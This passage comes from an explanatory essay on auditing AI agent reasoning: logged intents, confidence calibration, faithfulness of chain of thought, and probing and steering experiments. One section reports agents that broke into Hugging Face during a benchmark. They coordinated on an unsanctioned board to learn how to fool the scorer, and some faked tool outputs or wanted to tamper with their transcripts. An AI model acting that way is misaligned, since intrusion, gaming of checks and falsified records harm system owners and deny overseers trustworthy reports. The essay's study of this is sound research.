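where Mₖ stands for the messages so far, Cₖ for the framework's internal variables and Tₖ for the tool calls with their results. The reasoning at that step is

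Rₖ = (Iₖ, Oₖ, Nₖ, Pₖ)

that is, the intent, the observation, the inference and the version of the plan behind the step. Their proposition is that nobody can in general reconstruct the reasoning faithfully from the saved states, in a form that allows comparison across runs, unless the agent records it during the run. They locate the difficulty in intent, observation and inference.

Rules X and Y are based on Vispute and Kadam's example about intent. In run A, the agent checks the listener because it is working through the layers from the top. In run B, it checks because it noticed "TNS" in the error message. As they describe the runs, both produce identical tool calls and an identical state. But in the incident they print, "TNS" first appears in the result of the listener check, so the order of the entries rules out run B unless the full ticket contained those letters. If it did, the example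 works, but the states are identical only if the agents in both runs wrote the same text, since the saved messages would include any reason either agent gave.

Separating observation from inference is a different problem from having two possible explanations for one record. Anyone who later wants to know how the agent interpreted the listener result has to extract the interpretation from free text, with some error, and the wording varies with the model, the temperature and the prompt. Interpretations the agent never wrote down are lost. Those it worded unusually can still be read, though cataloguing them across 1,000 investigations is a serious problem.

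Vispute and Kadam claim only that one cannot recover an agent's reasons as a "stable, queryable representation", even when the full text of every model response is available. They do not claim that recovering the reasons is logically impossible, so their conclusion is more modest than the word "non-identifiability" suggests. The claim is persuasive because fixed fields make it much easier to find out, for example, how often experts reject an agent's verdicts when its confidence is below 0.7.

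One of their objections to reconstruction is that an intent found in the text afterwards may be a rationalisation, a plausible story that does not reflect how the agent decided. An intent that the agent enters in a form during the run, as they propose, may also be a rationalisation, because the same model writes the text and the form. Early recording does help in one respect, since an agent cannot adjust its intent to fit a result it has not yet seen. But in the printed example a single entry holds both the intent and the tool's output, so the agent may have filled in the intent after the listener check returned.

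Vispute and Kadam compare these self-reports to doctors' case notes and written legal opinions, which auditors rely on despite the same weakness. The comparison is a good argument for keeping such records, but it doesn't show whether they are accurate. To test their accuracy, Vispute and Kadam plan to have experts rate the intents on 50 randomly chosen steps. An expert can judge whether an intent makes sense and fits the action, but the intents of run A and run B would both pass such a review even if the agents had swapped them.

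### A motive for the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study how the agents had behaved and reasoned. The three reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had far more material than most auditors can expect. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, most of them very long and often many millions of tokens. After tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

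The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a program and return a secret string, the flag, as proof. The question about motive was whether they had gone to Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks or to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Either aim could lead an agent to the same private data. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed the agents wanted the answers.

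The agents already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to compute the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured in the intended way. Wanting the answers therefore doesn't explain why they continued, but wanting to get past the scorer does. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra describes how the agents, after finding the answers, kept coordinating and turned their attention to the scorer. The agents' chains of thought also fit this explanation. Greenblatt's short summary (2026), which has the same title as the investigation, reports that their most common reason for joining the break-in was to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents wrote instead that they wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared infrastructure and credentials.

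The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI did not check how an agent got its flag, so the computed flags would have earned full marks. An investigator with a perfect record of the agents' actions and the real test conditions would have seen no need for them to study the scorer. They studied it because of a false belief, which the investigators could identify from the messages and chain of thought.

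Wijk and colleagues conclude only that the break-in "seemed primarily motivated by" an interest in how the scorer worked, which leaves room for differences among the roughly 700 agents that took part. One influential agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be involved in hosting the programs the agents had to exploit. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection.

The investigators had good reasons to hedge. They could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either, so nobody could rerun that model's decisions without the belief about the scorer. The investigators also left most of the reading to agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, and found that these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the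 output of some tool calls. All the fakes they found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

The evidence against the answer-key motive is stronger than the evidence for the scorer motive, because it rests on what the agents had worked out and when, which the messages show. The evidence for the scorer motive depends more on what the agents wrote about themselves. At least 20% of them expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but they did not seem interested in altering their chain of thought, which one agent apparently assumed nobody was logging. If that assumption was common, the agents had little to gain from writing false reasons in their chain of thought, though a stated reason can be wrong without any intent to mislead.

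## What a stated confidence says and does not say

The verdict in the outage record has a stated confidence of 0.95. A single confidence figure can stand for at least four different quantities, and the log entry often doesn't specify which one the agent was prompted to give. An engineer might therefore read the 0.95 as a grade for the whole investigation, including the decision to begin with the listener, when it could be a different quantity.

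### Four readings of one number

The table gives all four for one imaginary outage investigation, with invented figures.

| Quantity | Value | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the verdict is true | 0.90 | Compare many verdicts with the causes that engineers later confirm |
| Lead of the verdict over the runner-up | 0.84 (0.90 against 0.06) | Get a probability for each rival |
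| Probability that the model would take the same first step again | 0.52 | Rerun the decision many times from the same context |
| Expected gain of the first step over the next best | 3.4 minutes lost | Work out the cost and likely result of each option |

A logged confidence of 0.80 doesn't show how far the verdict leads its closest rival, because that depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. The verdict may have one rival at 0.19 or ten at 0.02 each. With one rival, it leads by 0.61, and one well-chosen test could overturn it. With ten, it leads each by 0.78, and no single rival deserves much attention, although the verdict is just as likely to be wrong.

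The model in the table would start with the listener in 52 of 100 reruns. Suppose that in the other 48 it tests the network first, finds nothing wrong and then turns to the listener. Both routes lead to the same diagnosis, so the agent can be 0.90 sure of the diagnosis even though its choice of where to start is split almost evenly. A model can also be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong, if it makes the same mistake in every rerun.

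The expected gain also depends on how long each check takes. Suppose the listener is at fault with probability 0.6 and the network with probability 0.4, and the agent must observe the fault before repairing it. The listener check takes ten minutes and the network test takes one. Starting with the listener takes 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 10.4 minutes on average, and starting with the network takes 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7. Starting with the likelier cause therefore takes 3.4 minutes longer. With the same probabilities, if both checks took one minute, starting with the listener would save 0.2 minutes.

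Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, draw a similar line between the risk that a run will fail and the benefit of stepping in. They define the advantage of an intervention i, given the history h of the run, as

A(i, h) = E[U | do i, h] − E[U | continue, h]

where U is the value of the outcome and E the expected value. Two runs can be equally likely to go wrong and still differ greatly in this advantage. An agent can easily recover from opening the wrong file, but it can't take back an email to the wrong recipient.

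### Calibration and the Brier score

Only the probability that a verdict is true has a standard test. An agent is calibrated if, among all the verdicts it states with confidence p, a fraction p turn out to be true:

P(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

Here c is the stated confidence, and Y is 1 for a true verdict and 0 for a false one. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the two over n verdicts, so lower is better:

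Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − Yᵢ)²

Imagine three agents that each diagnose ten outages and get six right.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Correct verdicts | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.6 on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.8 on five, 0.4 on five | 4 of 5 and 2 of 5 | 0 | 0.20 |

In Agent A's Brier score, the six correct verdicts contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each and the four errors 0.9² = 0.81 each, for a total of 3.30, or an average of 0.33 per verdict. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct verdicts. Agent B has no such gap, but it states 0.6 every time, which doesn't help anyone decide which diagnoses to check. Agent C is equally well calibrated and also states higher confidence for the verdicts that are more likely to be correct, which improves its Brier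 score.

An agent also can't improve its expected Brier score, where lower is better, by exaggerating its confidence. If the true probability is p and the agent states c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest when c equals p. With a true probability of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 0.95 gives about 0.27.

Calibration is a property of a set of verdicts, so a single verdict at 0.95 is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. If it proves false, it may be one of the 5% that a well-calibrated agent would get wrong at that confidence. Good calibration also doesn't explain why the agent reached a particular verdict. Two agents can be equally well calibrated at 0.95 even if one weighs the system log and the other relies on having learned that dead listeners usually mean a memory shortage.

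Vispute and Kadam plan to test whether human experts agree more with the records that state higher confidence. That would be useful, but experts who read the agent's own account may be responding partly to how persuasive it is. It would be better to check the stated confidence against confirmed causes.

Calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole run either. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent whose two steps both depend on one coin toss. It correctly states 0.5 for each step, and multiplying gives 0.25 for the run. But if both steps need heads, the run succeeds half the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. An auditor therefore can't calculate a run's chance of success just by multiplying the confidences in its log.

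### How often confident agents are right

Most recent studies of agents find that they state far more confidence than their results justify. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes. A second agent, running on the same model and able to read the code, then estimated the probability that each finished patch was correct.

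| Model | Mean stated probability | Actual success | Brier score | Brier score for always stating the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The last column is calculated from the success rates. A forecaster who knew only those rates and never looked at a patch would have beaten all three reviewers.

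Asking the reviewer to look for bugs first reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell almost equally for good and bad patches. A statistical correction of its original estimates reduced the error to 0.01. Claude's estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, which suggests that it had found real problems, but the difference could be due to chance.

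Confidence during a run isn't much more informative. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten models 499 software tasks and asked them after every tool call to estimate their chance of success. All were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent to assess partial runs and found that confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs. It fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded, so a drop in confidence did not indicate failure.

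An average over a whole run can hide such drift. Lin and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, answer 300 questions and estimate at each step how likely its final answer was to be right. The agent was underconfident by 0.17 at the first step and overconfident by 0.32 at the sixth, yet the calibration error over all steps was only 0.125. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident at every step.

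The kind of tool an agent uses also seems to affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that compared confidence on questions the model got wrong both with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, average confidence in the wrong answers rose from 0.879 without tools to 0.948 after training with web search. On one set of mathematics problems, it fell from 0.968 to 0.868 after training with a code interpreter, which is still far too high for wrong answers. Retrieved text may make an answer look better supported than it is, while a program that fails is a clear reason for doubt. If the same holds for outages, an agent that reads runbooks may become surer of a wrong diagnosis than one that runs tests.

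*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of progress. It tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general assistant and customer service tasks, running each task five times and asking the agents afterwards to rate their confidence. Recent models, especially Claude, were noticeably better calibrated. On the assistant tasks, however, they were no better than earlier models at reporting higher confidence when they had succeeded than when they had failed. Agents that could solve a task also often did not solve it on every run, so an agent's confidence can become more accurate without its behaviour becoming more repeatable.

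Rabanser and colleagues also restricted the customer service benchmark to 26 of its 50 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Calibration looked better on those 26 tasks, since a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. Similar errors may inflate the gaps between confidence and accuracy in other studies, though probably not by 40 or 50 percentage points.

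### Stated confidence and other signals

Someone who distrusts the stated confidence can run the agent several times and count how often it reaches the same verdict. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) treats this agreement as a separate signal from the confidence the model states, and notes that it gives a score for the question rather than for a single trace and takes about ten times as much computation. If the agent names a memory shortage as the cause in nine of ten runs, its verdict on that ticket is stable, but all nine runs may share the same mistake. An agent could also state 0.95 in every run while naming a different cause each time.

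Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, compared stated confidence with the spread of the model's token probabilities. Before training, a small Qwen agent's stated confidence separated successful from failed runs at close to chance level in three simulated environments, and the token probabilities did better in all three. After training with a Brier reward, stated confidence did better than the token probabilities. In further experiments, however, the trained agent had mostly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Low stated confidence from such an agent may therefore mean that the ticket is hard rather than that this investigation has gone wrong.

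A model's internals may also contain a better estimate than the one it states. Researchers look for this estimate with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the model's internal activations. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's answers with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those with a stated confidence of 0.75 were right only 44% of the time. A probe on the same model had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidences. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies small circuits inside models that push stated confidence up, and reports that intervening on a few of their components improved calibration substantially. Both results suggest that part of the error arises when the model puts its confidence into words. But a probe for correctness only estimates whether an answer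 is true, and can't explain why an agent checked the listener first.

The confidence that models state is somewhat related to what they choose. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts that paid $1 for solving a coding task and cost $1 for failing. The models accepted and declined roughly as a rational decision-maker would given the probabilities they stated, and their results suffered mainly because those probabilities were too high. This is some evidence that the stated confidence reflects what guides the decision. However, the prompt asked for both the probability and the decision, so a model may have made one fit the other.

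### A more informative entry

A confidence label does not have to come from the model. *ARGUS* (2026) describes an agent for incidents in Kubernetes, a system that manages applications across many machines. The agent's software computes the label by fixed rules from the share of successful tool calls and the number of other sources. Anyone can check that calculation, but the agent can still blame the wrong component when every tool call succeeds. A log entry should therefore record who or what produced the label and exactly what it measures.

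It should also give a probability for each alternative it names. The original database verdict lists two rejected alternatives with a reason for each, but no probabilities. Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, go further with a diagnostic system that tracks competing hypotheses, conflicts in the evidence and the next checks to run. They tested it on 66 real incidents and scored the process separately from the final answer.

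In the outage, a fuller entry after step 1 might have looked like the first two columns below. The other columns follow from Bayes' theorem, assuming a kill message appears in the system log with probability 0.95 after a memory shortage, 0.01 after a manual stop and 0.03 otherwise. All the figures are invented.

| Why the listener on node 3 is down | Probability after step 1 | If the log shows a kill message | If it does not |
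|---|---|---|---|
| The node ran out of memory | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| An administrator stopped it | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Another cause | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

This entry shows a lead of only 0.15 and includes the observation that would put the administrator first. An engineer can see why reading the system log was a sensible next step, and after enough incidents she can check whether the probabilities were accurate.

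The agent would still supply the probabilities itself, and it may not account for its own doubts. In *AgenticPosesRanker* (2026), an agent that ranks how drug molecules might fit into proteins named specific weaknesses in its evidence but did not lower its overall confidence to match. It was right in two of the four cases it rated "high" and three of the four it rated "medium", though the study's ten cases are too few to establish a pattern. Even an agent that weighed its doubts properly could only guess how often it would make the same choice again, because measuring that requires rerunning it.

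## Stated reasons and private reasoning

The outage trace also contains the agent's own account of its choices. The agent logged an intent for the listener query, and it probably worked through the ticket in a chain of thought first. Both are stated reasons, and an engineer who wonders why the agent left the network alone will naturally start with them. Private reasoning is anything that influenced the choice but that the engineer never sees. It can be text that the model's provider withholds or summarises, text that the operator doesn't save, or computation the model never put into words.

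### Withheld text, unsaved text and unverbalised computation

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought from customers. It wanted to keep the text from competitors and to monitor it, which works best if nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning presentable. Codex likewise encrypts its reasoning entries. Anthropic began returning summaries of the reasoning with its Claude 4 models in May 2025. A different model writes the summaries, but customers pay for the full text. Practice varies by model and release, so a log should record whether a reasoning entry is the original text or a summary.

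Suppose the outage agent wrote 600 words of reasoning, in which it considered running the network test but decided against it because it thought it lacked permission. A summary such as "Checking the listener first" would be accurate but omit the one passage that answers the engineer's question. She can't recover that passage by logging more, because the provider doesn't send it to her. Only the provider can release it, as OpenAI did for the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.

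Unsaved text is much easier to deal with. The harness receives it but discards it, perhaps to save storage or because the tracing product has no field for it. The operator can start saving it with the next run. Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on her own servers can save every token.

No logging setting captures computation that a model doesn't put into words, because there is no text to save. Before a model writes a word, it passes the context through dozens of layers of arithmetic, and something in the context can make that word more likely without the model ever mentioning it. A researcher with access to the weights can save the activations, the numbers these layers produce, but then has to work out what they mean.

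Asking the agent to write more doesn't solve this, and turning on reasoning to get a better log can change the behaviour the operator wanted to study. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can answer with or without reasoning first, on deciding when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Without reasoning, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent and missed 2.6% of the moments when it should have spoken. With reasoning, those rates were 23.2% and 57.9%.

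### The stockings experiment

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists found that people's stated reasons can be unreliable. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when the experimenters suggested it.

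Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the process behind a judgement and explain it with whatever theory seems plausible. The shoppers weren't necessarily lying. The last pair of stockings may really have looked better made to them, but they didn't recognize why.

If models have this trouble, it may have a different cause. They learned to explain choices from text that people wrote, so a model can presumably give the usual reasons for checking a listener whether or not those reasons influenced its choice. This is Davidson's gap between having a reason and acting on it, and researchers can test for it if they plant the reason that influences the choice themselves.

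### Planted hints

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and added something to the prompt that favoured one option. In one version, the prompt contained several worked examples, and the correct answer to each was (A). The models shifted towards the favoured option, but of 426 explanations that supported the biased answer, the researchers found only one that explicitly named the bias.

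Later experiments turned this design into a rate. The experimenter asks each question with and without a hint, keeps the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and counts how many of the accompanying texts acknowledge the hint:

disclosure rate = switches that acknowledge the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the model mentions it in 10 of those 40, the disclosure rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because the model may not have used the hint on them. Some answers would also have changed if the model had been asked again without the hint, so experimenters have to correct for chance.

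In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another 2025 study with a similar design, Chua and Evans measured 59% for R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model that doesn't reason before it answers. Reasoning models seem to disclose more than their predecessors, but the difference between R1's two results shows how much the rate depends on the choice of hints and questions. All of these models are old by now, and current ones may have different rates.

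An operator could run the same test on the outage agent by adding a line to the ticket, such as "last week it was the listener", and recording how often the agent changes its first check and how often it mentions the line in its logged intent. If it rarely mentions the line when the check changes, it is omitting some of the reasons it acts on. That wouldn't show that it also omits ordinary reasons such as the error message, since a model may have learned that a stray remark is not an acceptable reason to cite.

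Reasoning that is incomplete in this sense can still be useful to someone monitoring an agent for trouble. Monitorability is the degree to which someone reading the chain of thought can detect or predict the behavior they care about, such as a plan to cheat. In 2025, METR repeated the hint experiments with hints that took real work to use, and found that models then nearly always wrote out that work. A model can use a hint like "the professor says A" without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps to decode a puzzle. In September 2026, OpenAI published a statement on the monitorability of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, so at least one developer now reports on this property for an individual model.

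Hint experiments show when a chain of thought leaves out something that influenced the model's answer, but they don't show when the model chose that answer. If it chose before writing the chain of thought, even sincere and detailed reasoning may only be a justification for the choice.

### A choice readable before the first word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such early choices in two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models chose whether to call a tool in tasks from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. The available tools could do what the user wanted in only some of the tasks.

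The researchers let each model reason and act, and noted whether it called a tool. They then took the activations from the moment just before the first reasoning token and trained a probe on them. The probe computes

p = σ(w · x)

where x is the list of activations, w a list of weights that the probe learns, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 or more counts as a prediction that the model will call a tool. They trained separate probes at later points in the reasoning and tested all of them on examples held out from training.

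They scored the probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a higher value to a randomly chosen case with a tool call than to a randomly chosen case without one. Suppose a probe gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three cases with a tool call, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two without. It ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

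Before either model started writing, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. It dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's predictions before the reasoning and at its end agreed more than 80% of the time.

To find out whether the early signal affected the choice, Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering, in which a researcher changes a model's activations while it runs. They averaged the activations before tool calls (μ₊) and before other responses (μ₋), took the difference v = μ₊ − μ₋, and added a multiple of it to the model's activations h:

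h′ = h + αv

A positive α steers the model towards a tool call and a negative one away from it. The researchers report that steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the rates for the strongest steering with reasoning switched on, each based on 100 test cases.

| Model and benchmark | Tool call turned into no call | No call turned into tool call |
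|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated choice between true and false. It flipped nothing.

The models' written reasoning often changed to support the flipped decision. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen noted that it couldn't play music and told the user so. When steered, it noted the same mismatch but concluded that setting the volume to 100 was the right response, and called the tool. The researchers had two other language models classify how the reasoning had changed. On When2Call, these judges agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen call a tool. They found that Qwen had invented facts, default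 values or user wishes to support the call in 53 of these cases, and had acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it in the other five.

Rationalisation was less dominant when the researchers suppressed a tool call. In 18 of the 27 such flips where the judges agreed, Qwen mainly hedged and re-examined the question at length. In 24 of 39 flips on BFCL, GLM visibly wavered between the two actions. A reader of those logs would at least have noticed something odd, whereas the "Baby Shark" log contains a poor argument but no trace of the vector that caused it.

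### A choice readable only near the end

Mendi and Bent got almost the opposite result with the assistant that decides when to speak. Just before the reasoning began, a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations reached an AUROC of 0.664. A simple classifier that used only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so the activations added very little. The probe still scored between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then 0.976 at the end.

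They also fine-tuned a version of the model to give its decision straight away. A probe could read the decision in this direct classifier at the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. The contrast is striking, but the direct classifier was trained differently and was about to output its decision as the next token.

The reasoning model did encode some information about the situation early. Each conversation had one of five kinds of gap for the assistant to fill, such as a factual error or an undefined term. A probe identified the kind 50.6% of the time before the reasoning and 33.5% at its end, compared with about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Mendi and Bent suggest that the model first recognises what sort of situation it is in and then works out what to do. Similarly, an agent diagnosing an outage might identify a connection fault at once but only later settle on the listener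 rather than the network.

To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, the researchers altered it. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%, so much of the effect came from disturbing the usual format. The model's actual first half preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the decisions than filler did. This modest difference is a fairer estimate of the content's contribution than the 27.7% figure.

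The late result is limited to 196 items with reconstructed three-line contexts, and on full conversations there was a modest early signal beyond the text. The model may also have written "so I should stay silent" by the end of its reasoning, in which case the probe only needs to detect a conclusion that anyone could read.

A result from an agent in a maze falls between these two. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal one move at a time. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose among the four directions. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the final quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average, then stayed the same from about the halfway point.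 In the 753 decisions where the researchers could find where the model commits to a move in its text, its preference had nearly always settled before that point, typically 523 tokens earlier.

The changes of preference rarely followed a corrected belief. Okcu and colleagues asked the model separately about its surroundings. Its preferred move changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its answers about the current state becoming correct or incorrect. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway. An agent's log could likewise contain an accurate statement of the evidence and a choice that ignores it.

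### What a probe may have picked up

The early result for tool calls is less conclusive than an AUROC above 0.90 suggests. An engineer who sees a ticket with a listener error can often predict the agent's first check, but that doesn't show the agent has already decided on it. A probe may likewise be picking up features of the question. Some When2Call prompts include no tools, and a probe that detects this will correctly predict that the model won't call one. Mendi and Bent guarded against this problem with their text-only classifier. Esakkiraja and colleagues describe no such baseline for their probes, so it's hard to say how much of the early signal reflects a decision by the model and how much reflects features of the question that make the outcome easy to predict.

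Even a signal that really belongs to the model may reflect a tendency that the model later overrides. Agreement between the start and the end of the reasoning was just over 80%, so the choice may have changed in nearly one case in five. On an evenly split choice, chance alone would produce agreement half the time. The maze agent changed its preference six times, which is another reason not to count an early reading as a decision.

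A probe may also detect the word the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out that a model that weighs several candidates has to name them, and just before it names one, its activations must contain the information it needs to write that name. To test this on an artificial reasoning task, they trained two probes at the token before the model first named a wrong candidate, one to predict that name and the other to predict the final answer.

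| Model | Next name: probe | Next name: guessing | Final answer: probe | Final answer: guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The probes predicted what the model was about to write, but very little about its final answer. When the researchers added an artificial signal for the final answer at a tenth of full strength, the probe detected it. This shows that the probe was sensitive to that kind of signal, but the models could have encoded the answer in some other form.

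Han and colleagues then found the opposite pattern. They gave Qwen3-8B general knowledge questions with four lettered options and let it reason before answering. The probe for the final answer beat a fixed guess of the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next letter beat it by only 23.0. Even before the model had mentioned any letter, the final-answer probe beat the fixed guess by 40.2 points. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was evidently detecting the model's choice rather than the correct answer. This is better evidence of an early leaning than a high score alone. But the task, model, probe and positions all differ between the two experiments, and an attempt to separate these factors failed because some probes did not train properly.

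### What steering can prove

Steering goes further than a probe because the researcher intervenes on the model and observes the effect. The flips in *Therefore I am. I Think* show that a direction found before the reasoning can influence the action, but not that the model had already settled the action at that point. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so the vector could have affected the reasoning or the final choice. At the strongest setting, Qwen was easier to flip with reasoning on than off, possibly because writing more tokens gave the vector more chances to act.

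The pushes were also very large. In most settings, the strongest was 12 times the average difference between the two groups of cases, and for GLM on BFCL it was 30 times. Such a push may put a model into a state it never reaches by itself, where it may produce odd arguments. The control with the unrelated vector shows that the size of a push alone doesn't flip the choice, but it can't show that the steered state occurs naturally. The experiment therefore shows that a model can write a justification for an action whose cause lies outside its text, but not how often this happens in unsteered runs.

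Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, controlled a model's tool calls with a much weaker intervention. They studied Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, so that its first token shows whether it is calling a tool. They built 500 pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb. The model called its tool when the verb was a word like "write" and answered in text when it was a word like "discuss". They averaged the difference in activations between the two versions at one layer, at the last position of the prompt. Adding that vector once, without scaling it, made the model call the tool on all the held-out "discuss" requests, and subtracting it stopped the calls on all the "write" requests.

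The same direction, rescaled for each kind of task, also controlled web searches, database queries and emails. In long customer service conversations with many tools, the original vector suppressed 36.7% of calls and turned 70.0% of text responses into calls. Random vectors of the same size suppressed 1.5% of calls and turned no text responses into calls. The group found a similar mechanism in seven models, though its strength varied somewhat. In another test, a random vector at one and a half times the usual size suppressed 16.2% of calls, so large random vectors can also affect behavior.

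Gong and colleagues also traced where the tendency to call a tool came from. The prompt contained role instructions, a description of the tool, and a template for writing a call. With all three, the probability of a call after a neutrally worded request was 0.85. It fell to almost zero without the template and was close to 1 with the template alone, even for requests to "discuss". Words like "discuss" then activated features that suppressed this tendency. An agent may query a database partly because its prompt explains how to format a query, but if asked to explain itself, it would more likely cite the ticket than the template.

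These findings concern only whether to call a tool, in a model that isn't reasoning, so we can infer little from them about how an agent picks the listener over the network. In the maze, where the agent did reason, steering hardly worked. Okcu and colleagues added a direction associated with a certain move to the last few tokens of the reasoning, and the agent switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as with a random direction. Changing the text worked far better. When they inserted the claim that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent switched every time its final move had a probability below 0.7 at that point, and in 62.5% of cases even when the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The steering may have failed because the researchers applied it in the wrong place, but the text of the reasoning clearly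 helped to determine the move.

### Unspoken but expressible

Unverbalised computation may include material that a model could put into words but doesn't. Anthropic researchers explored this possibility in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describe the main finding as a part of the model's internal representations that the model can report, located in a band of intermediate layers. The Anthropic researchers find this part with a method called the Jacobian lens, according to the explainer *J-Space*. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares it to the small share of human brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning, unlike the processing that keeps them upright.

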